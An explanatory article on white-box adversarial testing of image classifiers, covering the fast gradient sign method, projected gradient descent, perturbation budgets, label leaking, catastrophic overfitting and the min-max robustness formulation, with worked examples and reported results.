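# Open-box adversarial testing: using FGSM, PGD and related gradient attacks as safety tests

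## What open-box adversarial testing is

In open-box adversarial testing, the tester starts from an input that a machine-learning model handles correctly, such as a photograph of a road sign, and uses the model's internals to search for a small change that makes the model err. "Open-box", which most papers call "white-box", means that the tester has full access to the model's architecture, weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and gradients, which guide the search. The search methods come from research on attacks, and the two best known are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). Engineers now also use these methods to test models in products where a mistake could hurt someone.

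### A classifier, its loss and two gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input, here an image as a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Most modern classifiers turn the scores into probabilities. *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, opens with a standard example in which a network labels a photograph of a pig "pig" with 91% probability. After someone adds a faint, carefully chosen pattern to the pixels, the same network labels it "airliner" with 99% probability.

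The loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is, given the right answer. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. When the model assigns 91% to the correct class, "pig", the loss is about 0.09. When it assigns 99% to "airliner", "pig" can have at most 1%, so the loss is at least 4.6.

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss over many labelled examples. To find the direction of each adjustment, the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The gradient contains one number per weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all these rates in one backward pass through the network.

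The input gradient comes from the same loss and the same kind of pass, but now the weights stay fixed and the pixels vary. It has one number per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes, put the two problems next to each other:

$$\text{training:}\ \min_{\theta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x, y) \qquad\qquad \text{attack:}\ \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

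Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the input, $y$ for the correct label, $\delta$ for the change to the input and $\Delta$ for the set of changes that the test allows. The expression on the right defines the test, which is to find an allowed change that makes the loss as large as possible. Attacking a network this way requires little software beyond what is used to train it.

### How large a change

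Without a limit on the size of the change, the search would be trivial, since the tester could replace the picture of the pig with one of an airliner. This size is measured with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single input element. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

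Take a grey image of only four pixels, with brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and two ways of changing it.

| | Pixel values | L-infinity norm of the change | L2 norm of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50, 120, 180, 230 | – | – |
| Every pixel moves by 8 | 58, 112, 188, 222 | 8 | 16 |
| One pixel moves by 16 | 66, 120, 180, 230 | 16 | 16 |

The perturbation budget, usually written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change that the test allows, and it is meaningful only with a stated norm. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An L-infinity budget of 8 allows every value to change by 8, but does not allow even one value to change by 16. An L2 budget of 16 allows one value to change by 16 if the others stay the same, but does not allow every value to change by 8, because that change has an L2 norm of about 3,100.

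The input gradient shows which way to change each pixel, within the budget, to raise the loss. Suppose the gradient for these four pixels is +0.02, −0.03, +0.01 and −0.04 per step of brightness. Moving each pixel by 8 in the direction of its sign, as in the table (up, down, up, down), should raise the loss by about 8 × 0.10 = 0.8, enough to lower the probability of "pig" from 91% to roughly 41%. Brightening all four pixels by 8 is a change of the same size, but it should lower the loss. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same along the way. FGSM depends on that assumption much more than PGD, because FGSM takes a single step, while PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each.

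The reasonable budget depends on the task. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that because an image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. For handwritten digits, where each pixel amounts to "ink" or "no ink", they allowed changes of 0.25 of the whole range, because people can still read such digits easily. The limit does not have to be a norm, and Mądry and Kolter also list small rotations and shifts of the image.

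An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed within the budget so that the model makes a mistake even though the right answer has not changed. Testers need a rule, called the test oracle, for deciding whether the right answer is still the same. When the budget is small, they usually just copy the label of the original image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) define the term more broadly in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, where it covers any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it started as an input the model handled correctly. Testers need the narrower definition so that they can know the right answer without asking a person every time.

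### The 2013 discovery

The name "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). According to *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see what deep networks had learned, not to attack them, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

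Their search ran the other way round from the one above. Instead of fixing a budget and maximising the loss, they fixed a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest change $r$, in the L2 norm, that made the classifier output $l$ while every pixel stayed in its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard. They approximated it by minimising

$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x + r,\ l)$$

with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and searched for the smallest positive $c$ at which the result took the label $l$. That means many rounds of optimisation for a single image, and Goodfellow and colleagues later gave this cost as the reason why training on such examples had not been practical.

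The method worked on every network they tried. They got AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, to label a set of randomly chosen photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two brightness steps out of 255. On handwritten digits, the method was far more effective than random noise. A distortion of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero on the network for which they had computed it. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

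The errors also carried over from one network to another, which shows they were not accidents of a single training run. Szegedy and colleagues computed changes to images against one digit classifier, enlarged them to a distortion of 0.1 and tested the images on two other networks. A network with a different layout misclassified 98% of them, and one trained on a separate half of the data misclassified 43%. Random noise of the same size caused error rates under 3% on all three networks. Without the enlargement, the two other networks misclassified only 26% and 6% of the images, so most of the adversarial examples did not transfer.

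### From attackers to safety testers

Security researchers had got there separately. Biggio and Roli trace this work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a spammer could defeat a linear spam filter by changing a few well-chosen words. Many hoped that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tried to evade a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and the most aggressive strategy they could think of worked on only 0.025% of the malicious samples. The strategy failed because it was suited to linear classifiers, though they credited the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), a group that included Šrndić and Laskov, instead followed the gradient of the detector's score, within a maximum distance from the original file, and easily evaded nonlinear detectors. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against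 machine learning at test time*, first appeared in 2013.

By 2017 software engineers were using similar searches to find bugs. *DeepXplore* (2017) describes a tool that applies gradient ascent to the input, both to provoke wrong behaviour and to activate as many of the network's units as possible. The tool found thousands of errors in fifteen networks. *DeepTest* (2017) describes a way to test driving networks without assuming an attacker. The method alters road images in ways that should not matter, such as changing the lighting, and checks that the network still behaves much as before. It found thousands of errors in three of the best networks from a public self-driving competition.

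The same mathematical search serves two purposes. A security tester uses it to find out what an attacker could do, and must first establish what the attacker wants, knows and can alter. For instance, the author of a malicious PDF can add content to the file but cannot easily remove any without breaking it. A safety tester uses the same search to find errors that may occur without an attacker, such as those caused by a worn sensor or an odd shadow.

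The best argument for using these attacks as safety tests is that they can find rare failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails, whereas a search aimed directly at failures can. If a powerful adversary tries and fails to make the system misbehave, that is strong evidence that the system won't misbehave by chance either.

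This seems right, but only when the search fails. If a strong search finds nothing, that is evidence against errors from any kind of variation within the budget. A successful search shows that at least one bad input exists within the budget, but not how often such inputs will turn up. In Szegedy and colleagues' noise comparison, tiny chosen changes always made a digit classifier fail, but it still classified half the digits correctly under enormous random changes.

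Oddly, the small budget is easier to justify for safety than for security. Gilmer and colleagues went through the attack stories in the literature and found no real case in which the attacker needed a change that nobody could notice. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, since the viewers will put up with it. A driver who wants to avoid speed cameras can spray the number plate. An attacker can also change nothing, and submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. They asked researchers who study small changes either to widen their idea of an attacker or to give some other reason for the work, probably one outside security. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, supplies one: small changes matter when sensors wear out or the data drift slightly. (The survey files this under "robustness" and considers "safety" a mistaken name for it. That is a fair complaint,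 since safety is about harm, and a wrong label on its own harms nobody.)

The worst-case direction is less well suited to safety testing, because dirt on a lens does not follow the input gradient. The usual test combines a size limit best suited to natural variation with a direction best suited to an attacker. A good part of the dispute over these tests comes from that combination.

### What the tester needs

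To compute an input gradient, the tester needs the model's architecture and weights, a loss function, and the correct label for the input. The model must also be differentiable, or nearly so, from input to output. Neural networks usually meet this requirement, but decision trees do not, and Biggio and Roli note that testers then have to use more complex strategies or attack a differentiable substitute. A company testing its own model has all of this, while the buyer of a sealed camera unit probably has none of it.

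Closed-box testing, which most papers call "black-box", uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Testers can train a substitute model on similar data, run the gradient search on the substitute, and rely on the inputs that fool it to fool the original model too. Other methods don't use gradients. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, used a standard image-processing algorithm to find the visually prominent parts of a picture, then searched over changes to the pixels there. Given a minute per image, their method was competitive with existing attacks on small benchmark images.

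There is a strong case for using full access where it is possible. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a model that withstands an attacker with complete knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not hold. This argument assumes a competent search for attacks, which is hard to guarantee. The test also examines the model in isolation, outside the conditions in which it will be used. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, hold that attack techniques cannot by themselves certify a network, because their results do not provide clear assurance evidence.

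The errors are also hard to interpret. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable but lie close to virtually every test image, and said they did not know how often such inputs appear. Wicker and colleagues made a network misread a traffic light by changing a few pixels, but acknowledged that the example was somewhat artificial, since a real car would use other sensors before acting. It is therefore unclear what anyone can conclude about a system in use from an error that a gradient search finds in its model.

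## The fast gradient sign method

A year after Szegedy and colleagues published their slow search for adversarial examples, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with FGSM. This method computes the input gradient once and takes a single step, moving every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss.

### Why the sign is the best step

Write $g$ for the input gradient at the original image $x$, with one entry $g_i$ per pixel value. Near $x$, the loss is roughly a linear function of the pixels:

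$$\text{loss}(x+\delta) \approx \text{loss}(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

An L-infinity budget limits each $\delta_i$ to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$. It limits each one separately, so moving one pixel leaves no less room for the others, and the tester can maximise the sum one term at a time. Where $g_i$ is positive the best choice is $+\epsilon$, and where it is negative the best choice is $-\epsilon$. Either way the term adds $\epsilon|g_i|$ to the loss. Putting the terms together gives the formula:

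$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

FGSM uses the sign of each gradient entry and ignores its size, because when every pixel has the same separate limit, the predicted loss rises most if each one moves the full distance. In the earlier four-pixel example, where the gradient was +0.02, −0.03, +0.01 and −0.04, moving every pixel by 8 in the direction of its gradient's sign should raise the loss by 0.80. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest change is 8, moves the pixels by 4, −6, 2 and −8. It should raise the loss by only 0.60, since three of the pixels move less than the limit allows. Under an L2 budget, the best step is proportional to the gradient itself, because a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others.

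One run of the test goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the image and compute the loss against the correct label.
2. Backpropagate to the pixels to get the input gradient.
3. Take the sign of each entry, multiply by $\epsilon$ and add the result to the image.
4. Clip every pixel to its valid range.
5. Run the model on the new image and compare its prediction with the label.

Clipping affects pixels near the ends of the brightness scale. If a pixel at 250 moves up by 8, it exceeds the 8-bit maximum, so the program sets it to 255. Clipping can only shrink a change, so the image stays within the budget. Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.fgsm_attack*, implements the first four steps in about ten lines. An option in the code reverses the step to lower the loss for a chosen wrong label.

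The budget has to be in the same units as the pixels, so 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 becomes about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) ask users of their attack software to report its version and every parameter. They point out that without a standard implementation, a good score may mean that the model is robust or just that the attack was weakly implemented.

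### Many tiny changes add up

Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are fragile because they are too linear. They started from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Changing the inputs by $\eta$ changes the total, which they call the activation, by $w^\top\eta$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, then

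$$w^\top\eta = \epsilon\,m\,n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. The L-infinity norm of the change is $\epsilon$ however many inputs there are, but its effect grows in proportion to $n$.

Suppose a linear classifier has 100 inputs, every weight is +0.1 or −0.1, and a positive score means "pig". An image scores 0.5. With a budget of 0.1, the tester moves each input by 0.1 against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per input. The 100 small changes together lower the score by 1.0, to −0.5, so the classifier no longer labels the image "pig".

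If each input instead moves by +0.1 or −0.1 at random, independently of the rest, each still shifts the score by 0.01, but most of the shifts cancel out. The variances add up to 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, so the total shift has a standard deviation of 0.1. Bringing the score down to zero takes a shift of five standard deviations, so at least 75 of the 100 inputs must move in the direction that lowers the score. The chance of that is about three in ten million.

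More generally, the aimed shift grows with $n$ and the random one with $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 inputs, the aimed shift is ten times the typical random one, and with the 150,528 values of a colour photograph it would be nearly 400 times as large. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for the gradient in both training and testing. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with random changes of plus or minus $\epsilon$ to every pixel, and FGSM still made it misclassify 86.2% of test images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

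The argument is less certain when it moves from linear models to deep ones. Popular kinds of network unit are designed to behave almost linearly because that makes them easy to train. If networks are linear enough, a perturbation that is quick to compute and right for a linear model should fool them too. FGSM was partly a test of this idea, which later experiments examined more closely.

### The 2014 results

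Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Model | Data | Budget (L-infinity) | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax (a linear model for several classes) | MNIST, pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network (each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions) | MNIST, pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
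| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The maxout network's error rate on unchanged digits was below 1%. The MNIST budget is large, about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, and the change is easy to see. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 does not convert directly into brightness steps because preprocessing rescaled the pixels to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, which makes the budget about a fifth of a standard deviation. In a separate demonstration on a single photograph, a change of about one brightness step per pixel changed the classification by GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time.

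These models had no defences, and the figures are now of historical interest. They showed that one gradient computation per image could achieve most of what had previously required a long optimisation.

### Exact for logistic regression, approximate for deep networks

Logistic regression turns a linear score into a probability for one of two classes. With the label $y$ written as +1 or −1, its loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y(w^\top x + b)})$. This is a curve, but it depends on the image only through the score, and it always rises as the score moves towards the wrong class. The best direction for each pixel therefore depends only on the label and the sign of that pixel's weight, and it stays the same however far the image has moved. FGSM lands on the true worst point in the budget, where the loss is

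$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b)}\right)$$

and $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If a logistic regression model gets that one image right, no change within the budget can fool it, so for this model passing FGSM amounts to a proof. Few models pass: a classifier that separated 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of them wrong at a budget of 0.25.

The guarantee fails even for a linear model with ten classes, because its gradient mixes the weights of all the classes in proportions that change as the image changes. In a deep network, units also switch on and off as the pixels change. FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the original image, so a sign that is correct there may be wrong halfway to the edge of the budget.

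FGSM computes the gradient only once, which limits its strength on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that undefended networks' error rate under FGSM stayed between about 63% and 69% as the budget rose from 2 to 32 brightness levels. When they instead took many small steps, each towards the class to which the model gave the lowest probability, the error rate rose from about 77% at a budget of 2 to over 99% at a budget of 16. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that the cosine similarity between one-step and many-step changes on a standard ImageNet network averaged 0.13, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way.

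Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that, for small budgets, the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. But at a budget of 8 out of 255, a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist PGD classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. A tester who used only FGSM would have overstated the network's robust accuracy (the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack) by about ten percentage points.

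### A cheap first screen

An error that FGSM finds is real, and the tester can confirm it by measuring the change to the image and checking by eye that the right answer is still the same. If FGSM breaks a model on most images, the tester doesn't need a stronger attack to learn that the model is fragile. The tester learns much less from a pass, because FGSM tries only one point per image. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the allowed region has 2 to the power of 150,528 corners, and FGSM tries one of them.

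Testers still use FGSM because it takes little compute. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, makes it the main gradient test in an audit of models that classify breast tumours and predict deaths in intensive care. Eniolade chose it because it takes about one forward and one backward pass. The audit also includes a search that uses no gradients. But the models it counts as hardened were trained on inputs altered by FGSM, so their better FGSM scores are weak evidence of robustness.

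Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, warn against this overlap because a model can adapt to the one attack it trained on. They write that FGSM was never meant as a strong test of robustness, and that an evaluation may include it but should never use it as the only attack.

FGSM is also useful for checking stronger, multi-step attacks such as PGD. An attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as one with a single step, and if it does less, something is wrong with the evaluation. For example, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that a defence called Sabre scored higher against 100 steps of PGD than against a single step of FGSM in its original evaluation.

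### Label leaking

Because FGSM takes so little compute, Goodfellow and colleagues could also use it for adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated against it during training. Their training loss gave equal weight to the original digits and the FGSM versions. The maxout network's error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, which looks like a large gain in robustness.

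Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on FGSM images, using ImageNet. It correctly classified 76.6% of the original photographs and between 86% and 89% of the FGSM versions, depending on the budget. FGSM was therefore not working as an attack on this network, since it raised accuracy by about ten points.

They called the effect label leaking. The FGSM formula contains the correct label $y$, and because the single step is simple and predictable, the network can learn to recognise the change it makes and infer the label from it. They counted a label as leaked when the model classified the changed image correctly if the attack used the true label, but incorrectly if it did not. They found that the 2014 digit classifier had also leaked labels, at most 79 out of 10,000, few enough to be hidden by its ordinary errors.

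Their remedy was to keep the true label out of the attack, either by using the model's own prediction instead or by stepping towards an unlikely class. The second method removed the anomaly, and accuracy on the changed images fell to about 73%, slightly below accuracy on the originals. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack doesn't use the true label. One possible reason is that when the model gets an image wrong, a step away from its prediction may happen to land on the right class.

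Removing the leak did not make the network robust, either. Under the many-step attack at a budget of 16, its accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network with no adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues explained how a network can resist one-step attacks and still be this weak. During adversarial training, the model's own gradient produces the attacks, so the loss can fall in two ways. The model can learn to resist every change within the budget, or its loss can become so sharply curved around each image that the gradient points to harmless changes. They tested the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained, and a single step towards the least likely class gave an error rate of 26.6%. When they first used half of the same budget for a random step, to get away from the curved region, and then took the gradient step, the error rate rose to 64.8%.

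The switch from the first outcome to the second can be abrupt. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples. Within one pass through the training data, its accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, though it still resisted FGSM. Accuracy on unchanged images rose during the collapse, so nothing in the training figures looked wrong. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, report a network that had collapsed to 0% accuracy under PGD but had 76.6% under FGSM. They argue that the FGSM changes for such a network contain a pattern specific to each class, which works like the trigger of a backdoor (a planted signal that makes a model give a particular answer). This is close to label leaking, because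 the pattern reveals the class.

Single-step training does not always collapse. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that FGSM fine-tuning stayed stable at moderate budgets, whereas training from scratch collapsed. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), the best one-step methods, which add safeguards to plain FGSM, came within half a percentage point of the best PGD training on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of strong attacks, in less than half the time. Plain FGSM training was about 13 points behind. For every method, Pan and Yao kept the version of the model that did best under ten steps of PGD on held-out images, because testing with FGSM could not have revealed which versions had collapsed.

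## Projected gradient descent

PGD repeats the FGSM step many times, using smaller steps and computing a new gradient at each point. Whenever a step takes the image outside the budget, the program moves it back to the nearest allowed point, which is the "projection" in the name. The "descent" comes from optimisation, where people usually want to lower a function, although a tester using PGD raises the loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, still treats PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

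### The algorithm

Write $x^t$ for the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the projection. One step is then

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

and a full test of one image goes as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point inside the budget, usually by adding to each pixel a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$.
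2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project. Under an L-infinity budget, a pixel that is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value goes back to exactly $\epsilon$. Under an L2 budget, the whole change shrinks until its length is $\epsilon$.
5. Clip every pixel to its valid range.
6. Run the model on the result. If the prediction is wrong, save the image and stop. If not, return to 2, until the allotted steps run out.
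7. If the run found no error, restart from a new random point, up to the allotted number of restarts.

The image counts as correctly classified under attack only if every run fails. In *Testing the limits*, Zarras (2025) gives the same stopping rule for a single run, which ends after a fixed number of steps or at the first error, whichever comes sooner. A tester who also wants to know how high the loss can go has to let the search continue after the first error. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) keep the worst point from any step of any run, because the last point of a run may not be its worst.

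PGD needs one backward pass per step per run when no run finds an adversarial example for an image. With 100 steps and 20 runs, that is 2,000 passes, compared with one for FGSM.

### An example with two inputs

Suppose a model has only two inputs, $u$ and $v$. Both start at zero, and the budget lets each move by at most 1. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Let it be

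$$m(u,v) = 1 - u - 0.2v + 1.5uv$$

Here, lowering the margin raises the loss. The margin changes at a rate of $-1 + 1.5v$ as $u$ rises and $-0.2 + 1.5u$ as $v$ rises. At the starting point these rates are −1 and −0.2, so FGSM increases both inputs by the full budget and lands on (1, 1). If the rates had stayed constant, the margin there would be −0.2, which is an error. The actual margin is 1.3, higher than at the start, because the last term, $1.5uv$, has risen from 0 to 1.5.

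PGD from (0, 0) with steps of 0.25, leaving out the random start, does this:

| Step | u | v | Margin | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | u up, v up |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.79 | u up, v down |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | u up, v down |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.02 | u up, v down |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.65 | stop: wrong answer |

After one step the rate for $v$ has changed sign, so PGD reverses the direction in which it moves $v$, which a single-step attack cannot do. If the search continued after finding the error, step five would take $u$ to 1.25, the projection would return it to 1, and step six would reach (1, −1), where the margin is −1.3, the lowest in the budget.

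### Step size, step count and restarts

The step size and the number of steps determine how far the search can move. With steps of 0.1, PGD needs eight steps to find an error in the example, and a tester who stopped after four would record a pass with a margin of 0.6. Large steps can make the search oscillate. With a step size of 1, PGD jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the next step lowers both inputs and returns it to (0, 0), and it repeats this cycle indefinitely.

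In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) encountered the short-travel problem with a small neural network that detects network intrusions. They averaged its accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30, so a lower score means a stronger attack. PGD with ten steps of 0.01 was weaker than FGSM, scoring 0.761 against 0.713, but ten steps of 0.05 lowered PGD's score to 0.679. Ten steps of 0.01 can move an input by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget. (The paper attributes the weaker result to repeated clipping at small budgets, but its explanation miscalculates 10 times 0.01 as 0.30.) A tester can reduce this risk by trying more than one step size. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) runs PGD five times with steps of a quarter of the budget and five times with steps of a tenth, adds a one-step attack, and keeps the worst result for each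 image.

Restarts help when the search gets stuck at a point where more steps make no difference. Near the corner (−1, 1) of the example, the margin falls as $u$ decreases and $v$ increases, but at the corner both changes would exceed the budget. The search stays there with a margin of 0.3 and a correct answer, however many steps it has left. If the steps are very small, the search gets stuck from every starting point where $v$ exceeds $u$ by more than about 0.53, which covers 27% of the allowed square. One random start therefore misses the error about a quarter of the time, and three starts all miss it about 2% of the time.

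With unlimited computing power, more steps and more restarts are better. When computing power is limited, Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the other settings on a single run, then using the remaining compute for restarts. They found that the usual recipe, sign steps of a fixed size around a tenth of the perturbation budget, was never the best choice on any dataset or model they tried over a year. Their own starting point is Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each pixel's step based on its past gradients. They divide the step size by ten halfway through the run and again at three quarters.

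### The min-max problem

PGD was a standard method for constrained optimisation long before anyone used it to attack a classifier. Mądry and colleagues made it the reference attack by writing testing and training as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and labels drawn from the distribution $D$. The maximization inside the brackets is the tester's problem of finding the allowed change that does the most damage to a fixed network. The minimization outside is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep that damage small. Adversarial training alternates between the two.

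If the worst-case loss for an image is small enough, no allowed change can fool the network on it. This guarantee depends on finding the true maximum loss. An actual attack finds a damaging change but does not prove that it is the worst one, so the robust accuracy measured with that attack is an upper limit on the true figure.

The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, and a gradient search can stop at one that isn't the highest. To measure how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, and the changes that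 led to them were nearly at right angles to each other. PGD was evidently finding many different changes that raised the loss to about the same level.

From this they conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses input gradients but no higher derivatives, would find much better maxima than PGD, and they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD should also withstand other first-order attacks.

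They conceded that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist. Finding none in 100,000 starts shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 starts in 100,000 lead to one. Many such maxima could still exist in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a different kind of search might find them directly. The test also covered only ten images.

Two PGD runs that reach similar losses can still give different outcomes for the same image. A robust accuracy test checks whether any allowed change flips the prediction, so when an image is close to flipping, a small difference in loss can determine the outcome. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) shows this in its results for networks trained against PGD.

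| Data and L-infinity budget | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 | None | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 out of 255 | None | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

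On MNIST, increasing the number of starting points from 1 to 20 in a 100-step attack lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, so the attack's success depended on the starting point for about one in forty digits. Using 100 steps instead of 40 also strengthened the attack, possibly because 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by only 0.40, while the allowed range is 0.60 wide. A CIFAR-10 network of the same design without adversarial training classified 95.2% of unchanged images correctly, but only 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD.

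Mądry and colleagues also published two of their networks and invited others to break them, which was a harder test of the conjecture. The challenge page listed the MNIST network's accuracy as 89.62% under PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts. Gowal and colleagues lowered it to 88.21% with 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, or up to 1.8 million gradient computations per digit. On CIFAR-10 they lowered the listed 45.21% to 44.03%. The additional searching reduced accuracy by only one to one and a half percentage points, so the conjecture held up rather well for these two networks. This result is not reassuring for networks with gradient masking, because their gradients are useless to the attack.

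### The main variants

**The basic iterative method** is PGD without the random start. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) started at the original image and moved every pixel by one brightness level per step, clipping after each step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$. For a budget of 8 that gives ten steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach the limit. The two-input table above shows a run of this method. The method gives the same result every time, so restarting it is pointless.

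**Momentum** changes the direction of the step. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) keep a running total of past gradients, each scaled to the same size, and step along the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\,g_t + \frac{\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(\theta, x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(\theta, x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\cdot\text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

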